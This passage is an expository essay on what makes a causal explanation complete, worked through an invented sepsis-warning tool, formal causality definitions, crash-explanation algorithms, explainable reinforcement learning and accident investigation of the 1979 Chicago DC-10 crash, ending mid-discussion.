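# Causal completeness in AI explanations: how to test it and what it means for human oversight

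## What a causal explanation is, and what can be missing from it

A causal explanation is an account of what brought something about. Engineers give one after a machine fails, and doctors when a patient falls ill. AI systems now give them too, for events in the world and for their own recommendations. An explanation can leave out an important cause even if every sentence in it is true. Roughly, an explanation is causally complete when it includes enough of the causes to get from them to the outcome. It is easier to see how much is enough in a single case than in general.

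In this invented case, a 71-year-old woman has spent six days on a hospital ward with a urinary catheter. She takes steroids for a lung condition, and they weaken her defences against infection. On the sixth day her blood pressure drops and her kidneys almost stop producing urine. A nurse notices that the patient is confused. A doctor suspects an infection and orders antibiotics. Half an hour later the ward's decision-support tool, which advises the person making the decision, warns that the patient is developing sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. The screen lists two reasons, a fast pulse and a fever.

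### Why the patient is ill, and why the tool gave a warning

Someone on the ward might ask why the patient is deteriorating. Someone else might ask why the tool gave its warning. These questions have different answers, and a causal graph makes the difference visible. In such a graph, as *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs* (2026) sets it out, the nodes are variables, each arrow marks a causal dependence and its direction, and no path of arrows leads back to its own start. The patient's part of the graph runs:

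- catheter → bacteria in the urine
- bacteria in the urine + steroids → infection in the blood
- infection in the blood → widened blood vessels → low blood pressure → failing kidneys

The warning's part starts from the same infection:

- infection in the blood → fever and fast pulse
- infection in the blood → confusion → the doctor's suspicion → antibiotic order
- fever and fast pulse + antibiotic order → score of 65 → warning

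The tool adds up points and shows the warning when the total is 60 or above. Fever and a fast pulse together contribute 40, and an antibiotic order in the patient's record contributes 25.

No arrow runs from the fever, the score or the warning to the kidneys. An engineer could therefore explain the warning correctly, accounting for every point of the score, without mentioning the catheter, which the doctor has to remove. A physician could likewise explain the illness correctly and fully without mentioning the 25 points.

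Clinicians ask both kinds of question. *Directions for Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems* (Chari, Gruen and colleagues, 2020) lists nine types of explanation that a health-care provider might want. One traces the steps the system took to reach its recommendation, and another gives the biological basis for it. Research on interpretable machine learning has mostly focused on the system, and *Beyond Model Interpretability* (2024) notes that it typically tries to explain the model's prediction. Using that explanation to draw conclusions about the patient requires a further argument. *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022) holds that people can learn about the world by interpreting a model, but that without additional assumptions they learn only which things are associated. For example, the antibiotic order is associated with sepsis because doctors order antibiotics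 when they suspect sepsis. A reader who mistook the 25 points for a medical finding would conclude that antibiotics cause the disease.

The invented tool resembles a real one, the first version of the Epic sepsis model, which many US hospitals had installed. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) tested that model on 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. It measured, in effect, the chance that a patient who developed sepsis had received a higher score than one who did not, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. The result was 0.62 for predictions made before patients met the formal criteria for sepsis, and 0.47 when the researchers also excluded predictions made after staff had ordered a test or treatment that suggested they suspected sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis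 detection* (2024), Jenna Wiens, the study's corresponding author, suggested that this was because some of the model's data probably encode the clinicians' own suspicion. The drop is consistent with that explanation but doesn't prove it, because a model that has to predict earlier also has less data to use. Nor can a figure for thousands of stays show why the tool gave any one warning.

Epic has since changed the model. By its own count, 731 hospitals were using the new version in August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still ran the original. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) lists the use of antibiotics as predictors among the possible reasons for the first version's poor results. It tested the second version on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. The scores ranged from 0.82 to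 0.92 overall, and from 0.80 to 0.90 for predictions made before the clinicians' first orders. The size of the drop depends heavily on which order is taken as the sign that clinicians suspect sepsis. Another evaluation, *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, found little or no loss of accuracy before orders for cultures and antibiotics but, under one definition of sepsis, a fall to 0.75 before the first order for a lactate test.

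### Causes, interventions and counterfactuals

The catheter is a contributing factor in the woman's illness because she would not have fallen ill as she did without it, but it is not the whole cause. *Two Models of Scientific Explanation*, by the philosopher Carl Hempel (1962), illustrates the general point with soap bubbles that swell from under the rim of a freshly washed glass. The air inside warms up and pushes the soap film outward, but warming does this only if there is a film across the rim and the pressure outside stays roughly constant. Hempel concluded that a cause may have to be a whole set of circumstances that are sufficient together. People usually pick one member of the set and call it "the cause", a habit that Miller's review *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) surveys.

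We find out which factors belong in the set by intervening, which means setting a factor to a chosen value, in reality or in a model, and seeing what changes downstream. If an engineer deletes the antibiotic order from a copy of the patient's record and runs the tool again, the score drops to 40 and the warning disappears, but the patient is as ill as before. If the doctor instead gives a drug that tightens the blood vessels, the blood pressure rises and the kidneys begin to recover, but the infection does not change because it is upstream of the blood pressure. Observation alone would not reveal any of this, because an antibiotic order gives us reason to expect sepsis even though cancelling the order would not cure it.

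A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened in a particular case if some factor had been different. An example is the claim that the woman would not have developed the infection if a nurse had removed the catheter on the second day. The computer scientist Judea Pearl ranks counterfactuals above interventions, and interventions above associations, in a scheme that Chari and colleagues reproduce. An engineer with access to the tool can check a counterfactual about the warning directly, by running the tool again with one input changed. But nobody can rerun the patient's week, so a counterfactual about her rests on a causal model, which is based on what happened to other patients.

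### A working definition

An explanation is causally complete, for a stated outcome, level of detail and stopping point, if it names jointly sufficient causes at each step, skips no step and reaches the stopping point. The stopping point is chosen for a purpose, and the explanation need not give causes beyond it.

This definition combines ideas from several literatures but doesn't appear in exactly this form in any of them. Joint sufficiency comes from Hempel and from recent work on machine failures. In *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (2026), for example, a sufficient explanation of a crash is a minimal set of obstacles that still makes the system crash when the other obstacles are removed, and one crash can have several such sets. The requirement of unbroken steps reflects how causal graphs work, and psychologists have a version of it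 too. In *How people detect incomplete explanations*, Korman and Khemlani treat completeness as depending on identifying the relevant causal relations and connecting them. The definition includes a stopping point to address a difficulty Hempel raised about endless chains of causes.

Suppose the outcome is the kidney failure, the level of detail is whatever a ward doctor can measure or treat, and the stopping point is the source of the infection. A complete account then runs from the catheter, through the bacteria and the steroids, to the infection in the blood, the widened vessels, the low blood pressure and the failing kidneys. Removing one item at a time shows the different ways an account can be incomplete.

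If the account leaves out the steroids, the causes it lists are not jointly sufficient. Many people with catheters have bacteria in their urine but never develop a bloodstream infection, so the bacteria alone do not explain why this patient did. A doctor who reads the shortened account has no reason to reconsider the steroid dose.

Without the widened vessels and the low blood pressure, the account goes straight from the infection to the kidneys. Both ends are correct, but fluids and vessel-tightening drugs act on the missing steps, which are the part of the chain that the doctor can change within the hour.

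An explanation of a patient's illness that starts with the infection in the blood may be correct from there on, but it leaves out the catheter that caused the infection. A doctor who relies on it may treat the infection properly and leave the catheter in.

The explanation on the tool's screen is also incomplete. It lists pulse and fever as the reasons for the warning, but together they add up to only 40 of the 60 points required, which is enough to explain a raised score but not a warning.

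In medicine, "sufficient" has to be read somewhat loosely. Bacteria and steroids together make an infection of the blood much more likely, but they do not guarantee it. Hempel allowed for this, using the example of a hay fever attack that subsides after a dose of antihistamine. The drug makes relief highly probable, but no law makes it certain. In a later book, *Aspects of Scientific Explanation*, he argued against treating such explanations as incomplete merely because they are statistical. The tool needs no such allowance, because 65 is always above 60.

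### Soundness, faithfulness and length

An explanation is sound when everything it contains is true. Kulesza and colleagues varied soundness and completeness separately in a 2013 experiment with a music recommender. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019) describes their two terms as "nothing but the truth" (soundness) and "the whole truth" (completeness). The reasons on the ward's screen are sound because the patient does have a fever and a fast pulse, and both raised the score.

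A false account can also have every link that a complete one would have. Hempel's *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* discusses a wartime bridge that saboteurs blow up with dynamite while an atomic bomb is already falling towards it. The bomb would have been enough to destroy the bridge, and an explanation that traces the destruction to the bomb has no obvious gap. It is false because the dynamite had already destroyed the bridge when the pressure wave arrived. Checking the explanation for missing links would not expose this error, so someone has to check the facts.

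A system's explanation of its own output is faithful if it matches what produced that output, so faithfulness here depends only on what produced the warning. If the screen had listed the catheter as a reason, the explanation would have been unfaithful because the tool gives no points for catheters, even though the patient does have one and knowing this is more useful than knowing about the fever. Listing pulse and fever is faithful because both contributed to the warning, even if the list is incomplete.

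*Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019), a framework for assessing explanation methods, uses "completeness" in yet another sense, to mean how well an explanation generalises to the model's behaviour beyond the case at hand. Under the working definition above, an explanation of one patient's warning can be complete even if it is useless for the next patient.

An explanation's length is a poor guide to whether it leaves out something important. The screen could show the woman's age, her potassium level and thirty other readings that carry no points, and the total would still be 40. A short explanation is often good enough. Someone who says that butter melted because it was in a hot frying pan leaves out the law about butter and heat, and Hempel calls such an omission harmless because the speaker takes the missing part for granted. But it is harmless only if the listener can fill in that part. A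 doctor already knows that infection widens blood vessels, but she can't know that the antibiotic order adds 25 points unless the people who built the tool have told her.

An incomplete explanation can mislead someone who relies on advice. If the explanation lists only pulse and fever, a doctor may mistake the warning for a second opinion that agrees with hers, when her own order pushed the score over the threshold.

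### Can any explanation be complete?

The best-known objection comes from Hempel himself. In the 1962 essay he called the idea of completely explaining a concrete event, such as the destruction of Pompeii, "self-defeating", because any event has infinitely many aspects and no finite set of statements can account for them all. In *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* he wrote that a full description of the eruption of Vesuvius would have to include the path of the lava, its temperature at every point, and even the fact that the remains of certain victims are now on display in a museum in Naples. He also argued that if an explanation is complete only when it explains every fact and law it relies on, it never ends.

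Hempel accepts one kind of completeness, which is relative to the sentence stating what needs explaining. He describes it just before the passage about Pompeii. Korman and Khemlani therefore simplify his view when they cite him among philosophers who think the notion of a complete explanation makes no sense. In the book, he adds that people who ask for an explanation of an event normally have only certain aspects of it in mind, and that the context of the inquiry determines which.

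His copper rod example shows that whether an explanation is complete depends on that sentence. Someone heats the rod and stretches it at the same time, and it gets longer. Either the heat or the stretching is a complete explanation of why it lengthened at all. Explaining why it lengthened by a particular amount requires both factors and the laws that govern their joint effect. Likewise, in the hospital, pulse and fever would completely explain why the score rose to at least 40, but the doctor asked about the warning.

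The same applies to the level of detail. Nobody on the ward needs to know the position of each bacterium, and even philosophers who prize detailed mechanisms accept such omissions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* reports that Carl Craver acknowledges that an "ideally complete" explanation would often be very unwieldy and that there are legitimate practical reasons for leaving details out.

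Korman and Khemlani instead conclude from the objection that all explanations are incomplete on any objective notion of completeness, so researchers can only study why people feel that some are more complete than others. That conclusion seems too strong. Once someone has fixed the outcome, the level of detail and the stopping point, completeness can be tested without relying on anyone's feelings, for example by checking whether 40 points reach a threshold of 60.

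People can still dispute the choice of those three things, and can make it badly or to suit themselves. Ward staff who end their inquiry at the catheter have an explanation that is complete for the purpose of treating this patient. They also avoid asking why nobody checked for six days whether she still needed it. A hospital that wants fewer such infections would have to set the stopping point further back.

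## Formal definitions: sufficient causes, necessary causes and complete chains

To check whether an explanation lists enough causes or skips a step, we need a description of the causal relations that is exact enough to calculate with. Researchers usually use a structural causal model, which adds equations to a causal graph. Each variable inside the model has an equation that calculates its value from other variables. Other variables get their values from outside the model, and a context is one particular set of those outside values. If the graph has no loops, the context and the equations together determine every value in the model.

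The invented sepsis tool makes a small example. Let V be 1 if the patient has both a fever and a fast pulse, A be 1 if her record contains an antibiotic order, and W be 1 if the tool shows its warning. The equation for the warning is:

W = 1 if 40V + 25A ≥ 60, and otherwise W = 0

In the woman's context, V and A are both 1, so W is 1. An intervention replaces the equation for one variable with a fixed value and leaves the other equations unchanged. The notation (M, u) ⊨ [A ← 0](W = 0) means that in model M and context u, setting A to 0 makes W equal to 0. This statement is true here because 40 is less than 60.

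### Where the "but for" test fails

The simplest test of a cause is whether the outcome would have happened without it. The test works for the warning, which disappears if we take away either the vital signs or the order, but it fails when there is a backup cause.

Many later researchers build on the definitions in *Causes and Explanations* (Halpern and Pearl, 2008; first published in 2005), which develops them using an example of two arsonists who drop lit matches in different parts of a dry forest. In one version, the forest burns down only if both matches are dropped. Each match then passes the but-for test, because the forest would not have burned down without it. In the other version, either match is enough. If either arsonist had kept his match, the other match would still have burned the forest down, so the test implies that neither man caused the fire. Philosophers call this second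 case overdetermination.

Halpern and Pearl avoid the problem by asking whether the fire would depend on the first match in some altered situation. Roughly, X = x is an actual cause of an outcome if (1) X = x and the outcome both occurred, (2) changing X would change the outcome under some permitted setting of the other variables, and (3) no part of X = x is superfluous. If the second match had not fallen, the fire would have depended on the first, so the first match is a cause. By the same reasoning, so is the second.

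Preemption is harder. *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (2014) retells a story by Ned Hall in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. Billy's aim was just as good, so the bottle would have broken without her. We still want to say that her throw broke the bottle and his did not. (Hempel's dynamited bridge is a case of the same kind.)

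In a model that contains only the two throws and the bottle, the children's roles are identical. Its equation, by which the bottle breaks if either child throws, has the same form as the equation for the forest where either match is enough. The modeller has to add two variables, whether Suzy's rock hits and whether Billy's rock hits, and an equation by which Billy's rock hits only if he throws and Suzy's rock doesn't hit. If we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock didn't hit and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw would matter if Suzy's rock had missed. But the restrictions in the definition also require the bottle to break in that altered situation when we restore the fact that Billy's rock didn't hit. With neither rock hitting, the bottle doesn't break, so his throw isn't a cause.

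The intermediate steps help the reader follow the story, and they also keep the definition from counting a child whose rock hit nothing as a cause.

A backup cause can also hide discrimination. Beckers (2022), in *Causal Explanations and XAI* (XAI stands for explainable AI), imagines a company that hires a candidate only if neither of two interviewers objects. One objects to religious applicants and the other objects to applicants who aren't religious. The company rejects a religious applicant, but it would also have rejected her if she weren't religious, because the other interviewer would have objected. Her religion therefore made no difference to the result, and a fairness test based on "but for" reasoning detects no discrimination. On Beckers's definition of an actual cause, however, her religion caused the rejection through the first interviewer's objection.

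Researchers haven't settled on one definition. Ding, Manoorkar and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Kripke Models*, list three versions of Halpern and Pearl's alone (original, updated and modified). These versions can give different results for the arsonists. In the modified version, which Beckers reproduces, we may only hold other variables at their actual values. If either match was enough to start the fire, neither then qualifies as a cause on its own, and the smallest set on which the fire depends is both matches together. Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, observes that the exact meaning of "preemption" and "overdetermination" tends to remain elusive. He proposes a constraint on theories of causality and concludes that both main theories in the Halpern-Pearl tradition violate it. So in cases with backup causes, two careful people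 using different definitions can disagree about what a complete explanation has to list.

### What the asker already knows

For Halpern and Pearl, an explanation has to tell someone something new. They represent a person's uncertainty by the set K of contexts that she considers possible. X = x then explains an outcome, relative to K, if:

- the outcome occurs in every context in K, because she takes it as an established fact;
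- in every context in K where X = x is true, it is a sufficient cause of the outcome, which means that it meets the first two conditions for an actual cause;
- no smaller part of X = x would do;
- X = x is true in some contexts in K and false in others, so she doesn't know it yet.

Under this definition, what counts as an explanation depends on what the audience already knows. Halpern and Pearl borrow the case of a Mr Johansson, who has lung cancer after years of working in asbestos manufacturing. Someone who knows that asbestos causes cancer needs to be told about his job, while someone who knows about his job needs to be told that asbestos fibres are connected to cancer. Halpern and Pearl extend the definition to people who are unsure what causes what by allowing an explanation to include a statement about the causal model as well as a fact.

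The doctor on the ward already knows about her own antibiotic order, so what she needs from the screen is the tool's scoring rule.

They measure how far a partial explanation falls short of a complete one. Suppose Victoria has a tan, and someone explains that she went to the Canary Islands. She might have gone there in bad weather and got the tan at a salon, so the trip alone is not a complete explanation. Adding that it was sunny there makes it complete. If the chance of sun, given the tan and the trip, is 0.9, the trip is a partial explanation with a goodness of 0.9. By the same measure, bacteria in the urine would be a partial explanation of the woman's bloodstream infection, and adding the steroids would raise its goodness.

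But an explanation can score high on goodness without being useful. If the asker has the slightest doubt that there was oxygen in the forest, "there was oxygen" becomes a very good partial explanation of the fire. Halpern and Pearl therefore add a separate measure, explanatory power, which depends on how likely the stated cause was to bring about the outcome, judged before the outcome was known. Oxygen scores very low on this measure and a dropped match scores high. Halpern and Pearl say they have no rule for trading off these measures.

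An explanation can meet these requirements without describing the steps from cause to effect. The complete explanation of Victoria's tan names two facts that are together sufficient to cause it, but none of the steps in between.

### Sufficient as long as nobody interferes

Beckers has a practical reason for including the intermediate steps in the definition. In his example, a bank grants a loan if the applicant's income plus five times her savings is more than 225,000. Her savings are 30 per cent of her income plus an initial deposit. An applicant with an income of 50,000 and a deposit of 25,000 has savings of 40,000 and a total of 250,000, so she gets the loan.

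Suppose the bank tells her that her income and deposit are sufficient. They are what Beckers calls weakly sufficient, because the loan follows if nobody interferes with anything else. But if she concludes that she doesn't need such high savings and spends 20,000 of them, her total drops to 150,000 and the bank turns her down. Direct sufficiency is stricter and requires the outcome to follow whatever happens to all the other variables. Savings of 45,001 are directly sufficient, since five times that amount is already over the limit, but her income and deposit are not.

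Beckers's strong sufficiency lies between these two. It adds a set of variables N, the network that carries the influence from the causes to the outcome, so a sufficient explanation is a pair, (X = x, N). If X has the value x and nobody intervenes on the variables in N, the outcome follows whatever happens to the other variables. The causes must determine the value of every variable in N. For the loan, the explanation would be "your income and your deposit, as long as your savings go on depending on them as they do now". Beckers also asks for as few causes and as small a network as possible.

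This comes closer than Halpern and Pearl's definition to requiring that an explanation skip no step, although it keeps only the steps that someone must leave alone. The requirement adds nothing when no input causally affects another, because Beckers proves that weak, strong and direct sufficiency are then equivalent. Many methods for explaining AI predictions assume that inputs don't affect each other, because the true causal model is hard to find, but Beckers says this assumption "rarely holds".

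Sufficiency doesn't guarantee that the listed items are causes either. In another of Beckers's examples, a short circuit starts a fire in an office, and the fire sets off the sprinklers, which put it out. Given working sprinklers, the fire is sufficient for the building not to burn down. Beckers excludes it as a cause because its absence would have explained the same outcome better, without relying on the sprinklers.

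### Reproducing a crash and avoiding it

Engineers investigating a failure may want to reproduce it to study it, or to prevent it from recurring. In *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, Tom Yaacov, Khen Elimelech, Hana Chockler and Moshe Vardi argue that these aims need different explanations. In their example, a neural network steers a simulated car along a track with obstacles. The car crashes, and they want to know which obstacles were responsible.

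Their causal model has one variable for each obstacle, which is 1 if the obstacle is on the track and 0 if it isn't. V is the set of these variables. The outcome O is 1 if a new run ends the same way as the original and 0 otherwise. The context u₀ is the empty track, and u₁ is the original scene with every obstacle in place.

A set V_suf of obstacles is a sufficient explanation of the crash if

(M, u₀) ⊨ [V_suf ← 1](O = 1)

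and no smaller part of V_suf meets this condition. In words, the engineer starts with an empty track, puts back only these obstacles, and the car crashes as before.

A set V_nec is a necessary explanation if

(M, u₁) ⊨ [V_nec ← 0](O = 0)

and again no smaller part will do. Here the engineer starts with the full track, takes away only these obstacles, and the car no longer crashes in the same way.

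In the running example, the car hits obstacle 6. Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are a sufficient explanation for the crash, and so are 1, 5 and 6. An engineer who knew only about the first set might try to prevent the crash by moving obstacle 3, but the car would still crash because 1, 5 and 6 would still be there. Removing 1 and 3 together changes the outcome, so they form a necessary explanation. But an engineer who knew only about this pair could not reproduce the crash by putting 1 and 3 on an otherwise empty track.

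If adding obstacles can only make the crash more likely, we can work out the necessary sets from a full list of sufficient ones. In that case, any removal that prevents the crash must break up every sufficient set, as removing 1 and 3 does for both sets above. This method can fail for a car that steers around obstacles, because an extra obstacle may push it onto a safer path.

For the same reason, the formal definition of sufficiency is weaker than the description in Yaacov and colleagues' introduction. The formula tests only whether the failure still occurs when the other elements are removed, while the introduction says a sufficient set produces the failure even if they change or disappear. Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 would therefore count as sufficient even if a fourth obstacle could save the car. The definition of necessity is also too loose, because O records whether the car crashes in the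 same way, and a run in which it hits a different obstacle therefore counts as a changed outcome.

### The cost of an exact answer

The computation needed to find these sets exactly grows quickly. Testing a set takes a simulation run, and each extra removable obstacle doubles the number of possible sets, which reaches 262,144 with 18 obstacles. Yaacov and colleagues call the exact computation intractable and use a faster method for necessary explanations. Their program removes obstacles at random 50 times and records which removals change the outcome. It then gives each obstacle a degree of responsibility, which is 1 divided by the number of obstacles in the smallest outcome-changing removal that includes it. Obstacle 3 in the example would score ½, because it makes a difference only together with obstacle 1. The program removes obstacles in order of their scores until the outcome changes,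 then puts back any that turn out not to matter. A bad estimate of responsibility makes the search slower, but the result is still a valid necessary explanation.

They tested this on 15 track configurations in two driving simulators, with 100 crashes for each and between 15 and 19 obstacles per scene. The program was not allowed to remove the obstacle the car had hit, since that would be an uninteresting answer. For comparison they ran an exhaustive search that tries the smallest sets first and stops when one works. The shortcut needed fewer simulation runs in every setting, but the savings varied from about 5 to 78 per cent:

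| Simulator and track | Obstacles | Exhaustive search | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteRacer, long narrow segmented track | 18 | 447 | 97 |
| LiteRacer, short narrow segmented track | 19 | 3,169 | 2,305 |
| MetaDrive, curve | 19 | 340 | 324 |

They also tested whether necessary explanations help to repair a scene. The task was to find a similar scene without a given crash, using at most 400 simulation runs. Their method used a third of the runs to find necessary explanations and then moved only the obstacles in those explanations. In LiteRacer it always succeeded, but so did random changes, so the success rate there is little evidence that explanations help. The size of the change is more informative. On one short, narrow track with 19 obstacles, their scenes were on average 0.42 from the original, compared with 1.03 for random changes and 0.67 for DeCaF, an earlier method that learns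 from previous runs. In MetaDrive, the harder simulator, no method succeeded every time, but theirs had the highest success rate in all settings.

This analysis covers only which obstacles mattered. The model contains obstacles and an outcome with nothing in between, and no obstacle affects another, so Beckers's kinds of sufficiency are equivalent here. The model can establish that obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are sufficient, but not how obstacle 3 changed the car's heading so that it ended up at obstacle 6. An explanation with the right obstacles but an invented route would therefore pass the test. The test checks only joint sufficiency, with the obstacles as the stopping point.

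The definition in *Program Actions as Actual Causes* (Datta, Garg and colleagues, 2015) takes the order of events into account. It starts from a log of what several interacting programs did before a security breach, finds a minimal opening stretch of the log that is enough to recreate the breach, and then sets aside steps that merely kept the programs running. In the paper's example, a user sends her password to an attacker after three notary services falsely vouch for the attacker's key. Any two would have been enough for her to trust it, so the definition finds three separate causes, and a different notary's answer is irrelevant to each. The definition handles overdetermination and preserves the order of events, but it needs a log of the individual steps.

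### Complete chains for a game-playing agent

Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, define completeness in terms of the causal chain. They explain the actions of an agent trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which actions to take. The agent's goal in StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players build bases and armies, is to destroy enemy units and buildings. In their causal graph, the nodes are quantities in the game and each arrow belongs to an action. Building a supply depot increases the number of depots, which affects the size of the army, which affects how many enemy units and buildings the agent destroys.

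Under their definition, a complete explanation of an action gives the value of every variable in the chain, from the first one the action affects to the ones at the end that bring the reward. Because a long chain could overwhelm the reader, they also define a minimally complete explanation, which keeps only the first variable, the variables at the end and the ones immediately before the end. If a chain had six variables in a row, the second, third and fourth would be left out. The depot chain is too short for anything to be left out.

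Suppose a viewer asks why the agent didn't build barracks. The program answers that building a supply depot is more desirable, to have more depots, since the goal is to destroy more units and buildings. This answer leaves out the army, although the army links the depots to the destruction. A "why not" answer includes only what differs between the two options, and the size of the army was the same in both. By the working definition, the answer skips a step that the reader has to fill in. In the user study, a diagram of the relevant part of the graph appeared next to the text.

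For that study, Madumal and colleagues recruited 120 people online and divided them evenly among four groups. The first watched the game without explanations. The second read an older type of explanation, which states that an action is likely to increase some relevant variable. The third read the causal explanations, and the fourth read a more detailed causal version that included the agent's smallest individual actions. After five clips, the participants watched eight new ones and predicted what the agent would do next. A correct answer earned two points and "I don't know" earned one, so the maximum score was 16, and someone who always answered "I don't know" would score 8.

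| Explanation | Mean score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Causal | 10.90 |
| Detailed causal | 10.20 |
| Relevant variable | 8.97 |
| None | 8.53 |

The causal explanations did significantly better than no explanation (p = 0.006) and the relevant-variable explanations (p = 0.034). The detailed version did not differ significantly from any of the others. Participants also rated the causal explanations 0.87 points higher for completeness than the relevant-variable ones on a five-point scale. Trust in the agent did not differ significantly between the groups.

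The study is evidence that explanations with causal chains help people predict what an agent will do. It didn't compare complete explanations with minimally complete ones, so we can't tell from it how much of the chain people need. The detailed version showed no sign that more detail helps, but with 30 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest difference.

These chains run forward, from the action to its expected rewards. They explain the agent's choice only if the agent chose the action because of those effects, which the definition does not guarantee. Madumal and colleagues checked this indirectly, by using their causal model to predict the agent's next action. The predictions were right 94.7 per cent of the time in StarCraft, but in the five other test environments the best figures ranged from 56.9 to 86.0 per cent. Even a model that predicts the agent's actions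 well can arrive at its predictions differently from how the agent chooses its actions.

*Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) analysed 240 explanations of such an agent that 30 participants wrote in their own words. The explanations mostly referred to a future action that the current one makes possible, such as attacking once marines are trained. A chain made up of depots, army and destroyed buildings could include every game quantity in the graph and still leave out the attack.

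### A correct causal model

All these definitions test an explanation against a causal model that they assume is correct. Beckers says that he assumes perfect knowledge of the model. Madumal and colleagues learned their equations from the agent's games, but someone had to draw the causal graph by hand first. Yu, Ruan and Xing (2023), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model*, remove that requirement by using statistical tests to find which variables depend on which. To keep the explanations short, their program then ignores any influence below a chosen threshold. A chain that looks complete may therefore omit causes weaker than that threshold.

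The choice of variables matters as much as the arrows between them. Halpern and Pearl describe a television that has sound but no picture. The owner knows that a faulty picture tube can cause this, and that the picture sometimes disappears for reasons unknown to her. If the model leaves out those unknown reasons, there may be no complete explanation of the blank screen. The modeller can add a variable for them, and the definition then accepts that variable as an explanation, although nobody has learned anything about the television. Halpern and Pearl remark that people have introduced gods in this way, and that medicine names clusters of symptoms so that the names can serve as explanations.

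Yaacov and colleagues avoid much of this difficulty because they can run the simulator. They can test whether three obstacles make the simulated car crash without a theory of how the neural network steers. Nobody can do that with a patient, or with an aircraft that has already crashed. In those cases, people have to argue for each causal link from the evidence that remains, so accident investigators have developed methods such as Why-Because Analysis, which test each link in a chain of causes for necessity and sufficiency.

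## Accident investigations: checking a published chain of causes

Peter Ladkin and colleagues at Bielefeld University in Germany developed Why-Because Analysis for accidents in which machines, people, procedures and weather all play a part. The analyst draws a causal graph of the accident and tests each part by working out from the evidence what would have happened without it. Anyone with an accident report can test the investigators' published explanation in the same way. Ladkin and his colleague Karsten Loer did this with several official reports and found that the statements of cause left out factors that the investigators had described elsewhere in the same report.

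### Two tests for each part of the graph

The analyst starts by listing facts that may have contributed to the accident. *An Example of Why-Because Analysis*, a textbook chapter that works through an air crash, gives the usual number of facts as 20 to 150. The analyst then identifies the accident and works backwards, looking for its direct causes, then the causes of those, and so on.

For each possible cause A and effect B, she applies the counterfactual test, which is the but-for test with everything else staying the same except what A caused. She draws an arrow from A to B only if B would not have happened without A, which makes A a "necessary causal factor" in B. In *Analysing Aviation Accidents Using WB-Analysis*, Ladkin and Loer take this criterion from the philosopher David Lewis, who compares what happened with the possible world most like ours in which A did not happen. The test gives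 wrong answers in cases of overdetermination, so analysts have to recognise those cases and judge them separately.

Something that did not happen can also be a cause. Because an analyst could list such omissions forever, she may include one only if a rule or procedure required the missing action.

The counterfactual test keeps irrelevant facts out of the graph but does not reveal missing ones. To check for missing causes, the analyst uses the causal sufficiency test, which Sanders describes in *Why-Because Analysis*. The analyst asks whether an effect must occur when all its listed causes are present. If not, the list is missing at least one cause.

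In *Formalism Helps in Describing Accidents*, Ladkin and Loer give the example of an aircraft that stalls and hits the ground. In a stall, the wings lose lift because air no longer flows smoothly over them. The stall passes the counterfactual test. At 100 feet it is probably also enough to explain the impact, but at 6,000 feet the pilots would normally have time to recover, so the analyst has to add that they did not recover in time. Ladkin and Loer would add this even at 100 feet, where everyone takes it for granted, because stating it might lead someone to study how to recover from a stall that close to the ground.

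Sanders writes that if every small section of the graph passes both tests, the entire graph passes. For sufficiency, the reasoning starts with the earliest causes. If they make the next events inevitable, and those events make the accident inevitable, then the earliest causes make the accident inevitable too. Because the graph has no loops, the analyst can repeat this reasoning from the bottom to the top without having to judge the whole accident at once.

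Necessity doesn't carry over in the same way. In Beckers's office fire example, the fire set off the sprinklers, which saved the building. Both links pass the counterfactual test, but the building would also have survived without the fire. So a graph can have a correct arrow at every step even though removing a distant cause would not have changed the outcome. Lewis still counts the distant factor as a cause if a chain of such links connects it to the outcome. Someone who wants to prevent the next accident should therefore check directly whether this one would still have happened without the distant cause.

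The method's developers claim only "relative completeness" for a graph that passes, meaning that it is complete relative to the facts on the list and to the points where the analyst stopped asking why. The sufficiency test doesn't apply to the earliest causes in the graph, because the graph lists no causes for them.

### The missing step in the Chicago DC-10 report

On 25 May 1979, an American Airlines DC-10 taking off from Chicago lost its left engine and the pylon that attached the engine to the wing. The slats on the left wing then retracted. Slats are movable panels along a wing's front edge that let it fly more slowly without stalling. The left wing stalled, and the aircraft rolled and crashed.

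The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published a one-paragraph statement of the probable cause. Ladkin and Loer rewrote it as a chain:

- improper maintenance → engine and pylon separate
- engine and pylon separate → left slats retract + stall warning fails + slat warning fails
- left slats retract + stall warning fails + slat warning fails → left wing stalls → aircraft rolls → crash

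The slat warning would have told the pilots that the slats on the two wings no longer matched.

Ladkin and Loer first noticed that the two failed warnings don't seem to belong among the causes of the stall. A warning can affect what pilots do, but it can't keep air flowing over a wing. If we remove the warnings from the causes, only the retracted slats remain.

But the official chain is incomplete between the slats and the stall, because the retracted slats did not make the stall inevitable. The NTSB's report described simulator tests in which the aircraft remained controllable with the left slats retracted, provided that it flew faster than the left wing's stall speed, which the retraction had raised to 159 knots.

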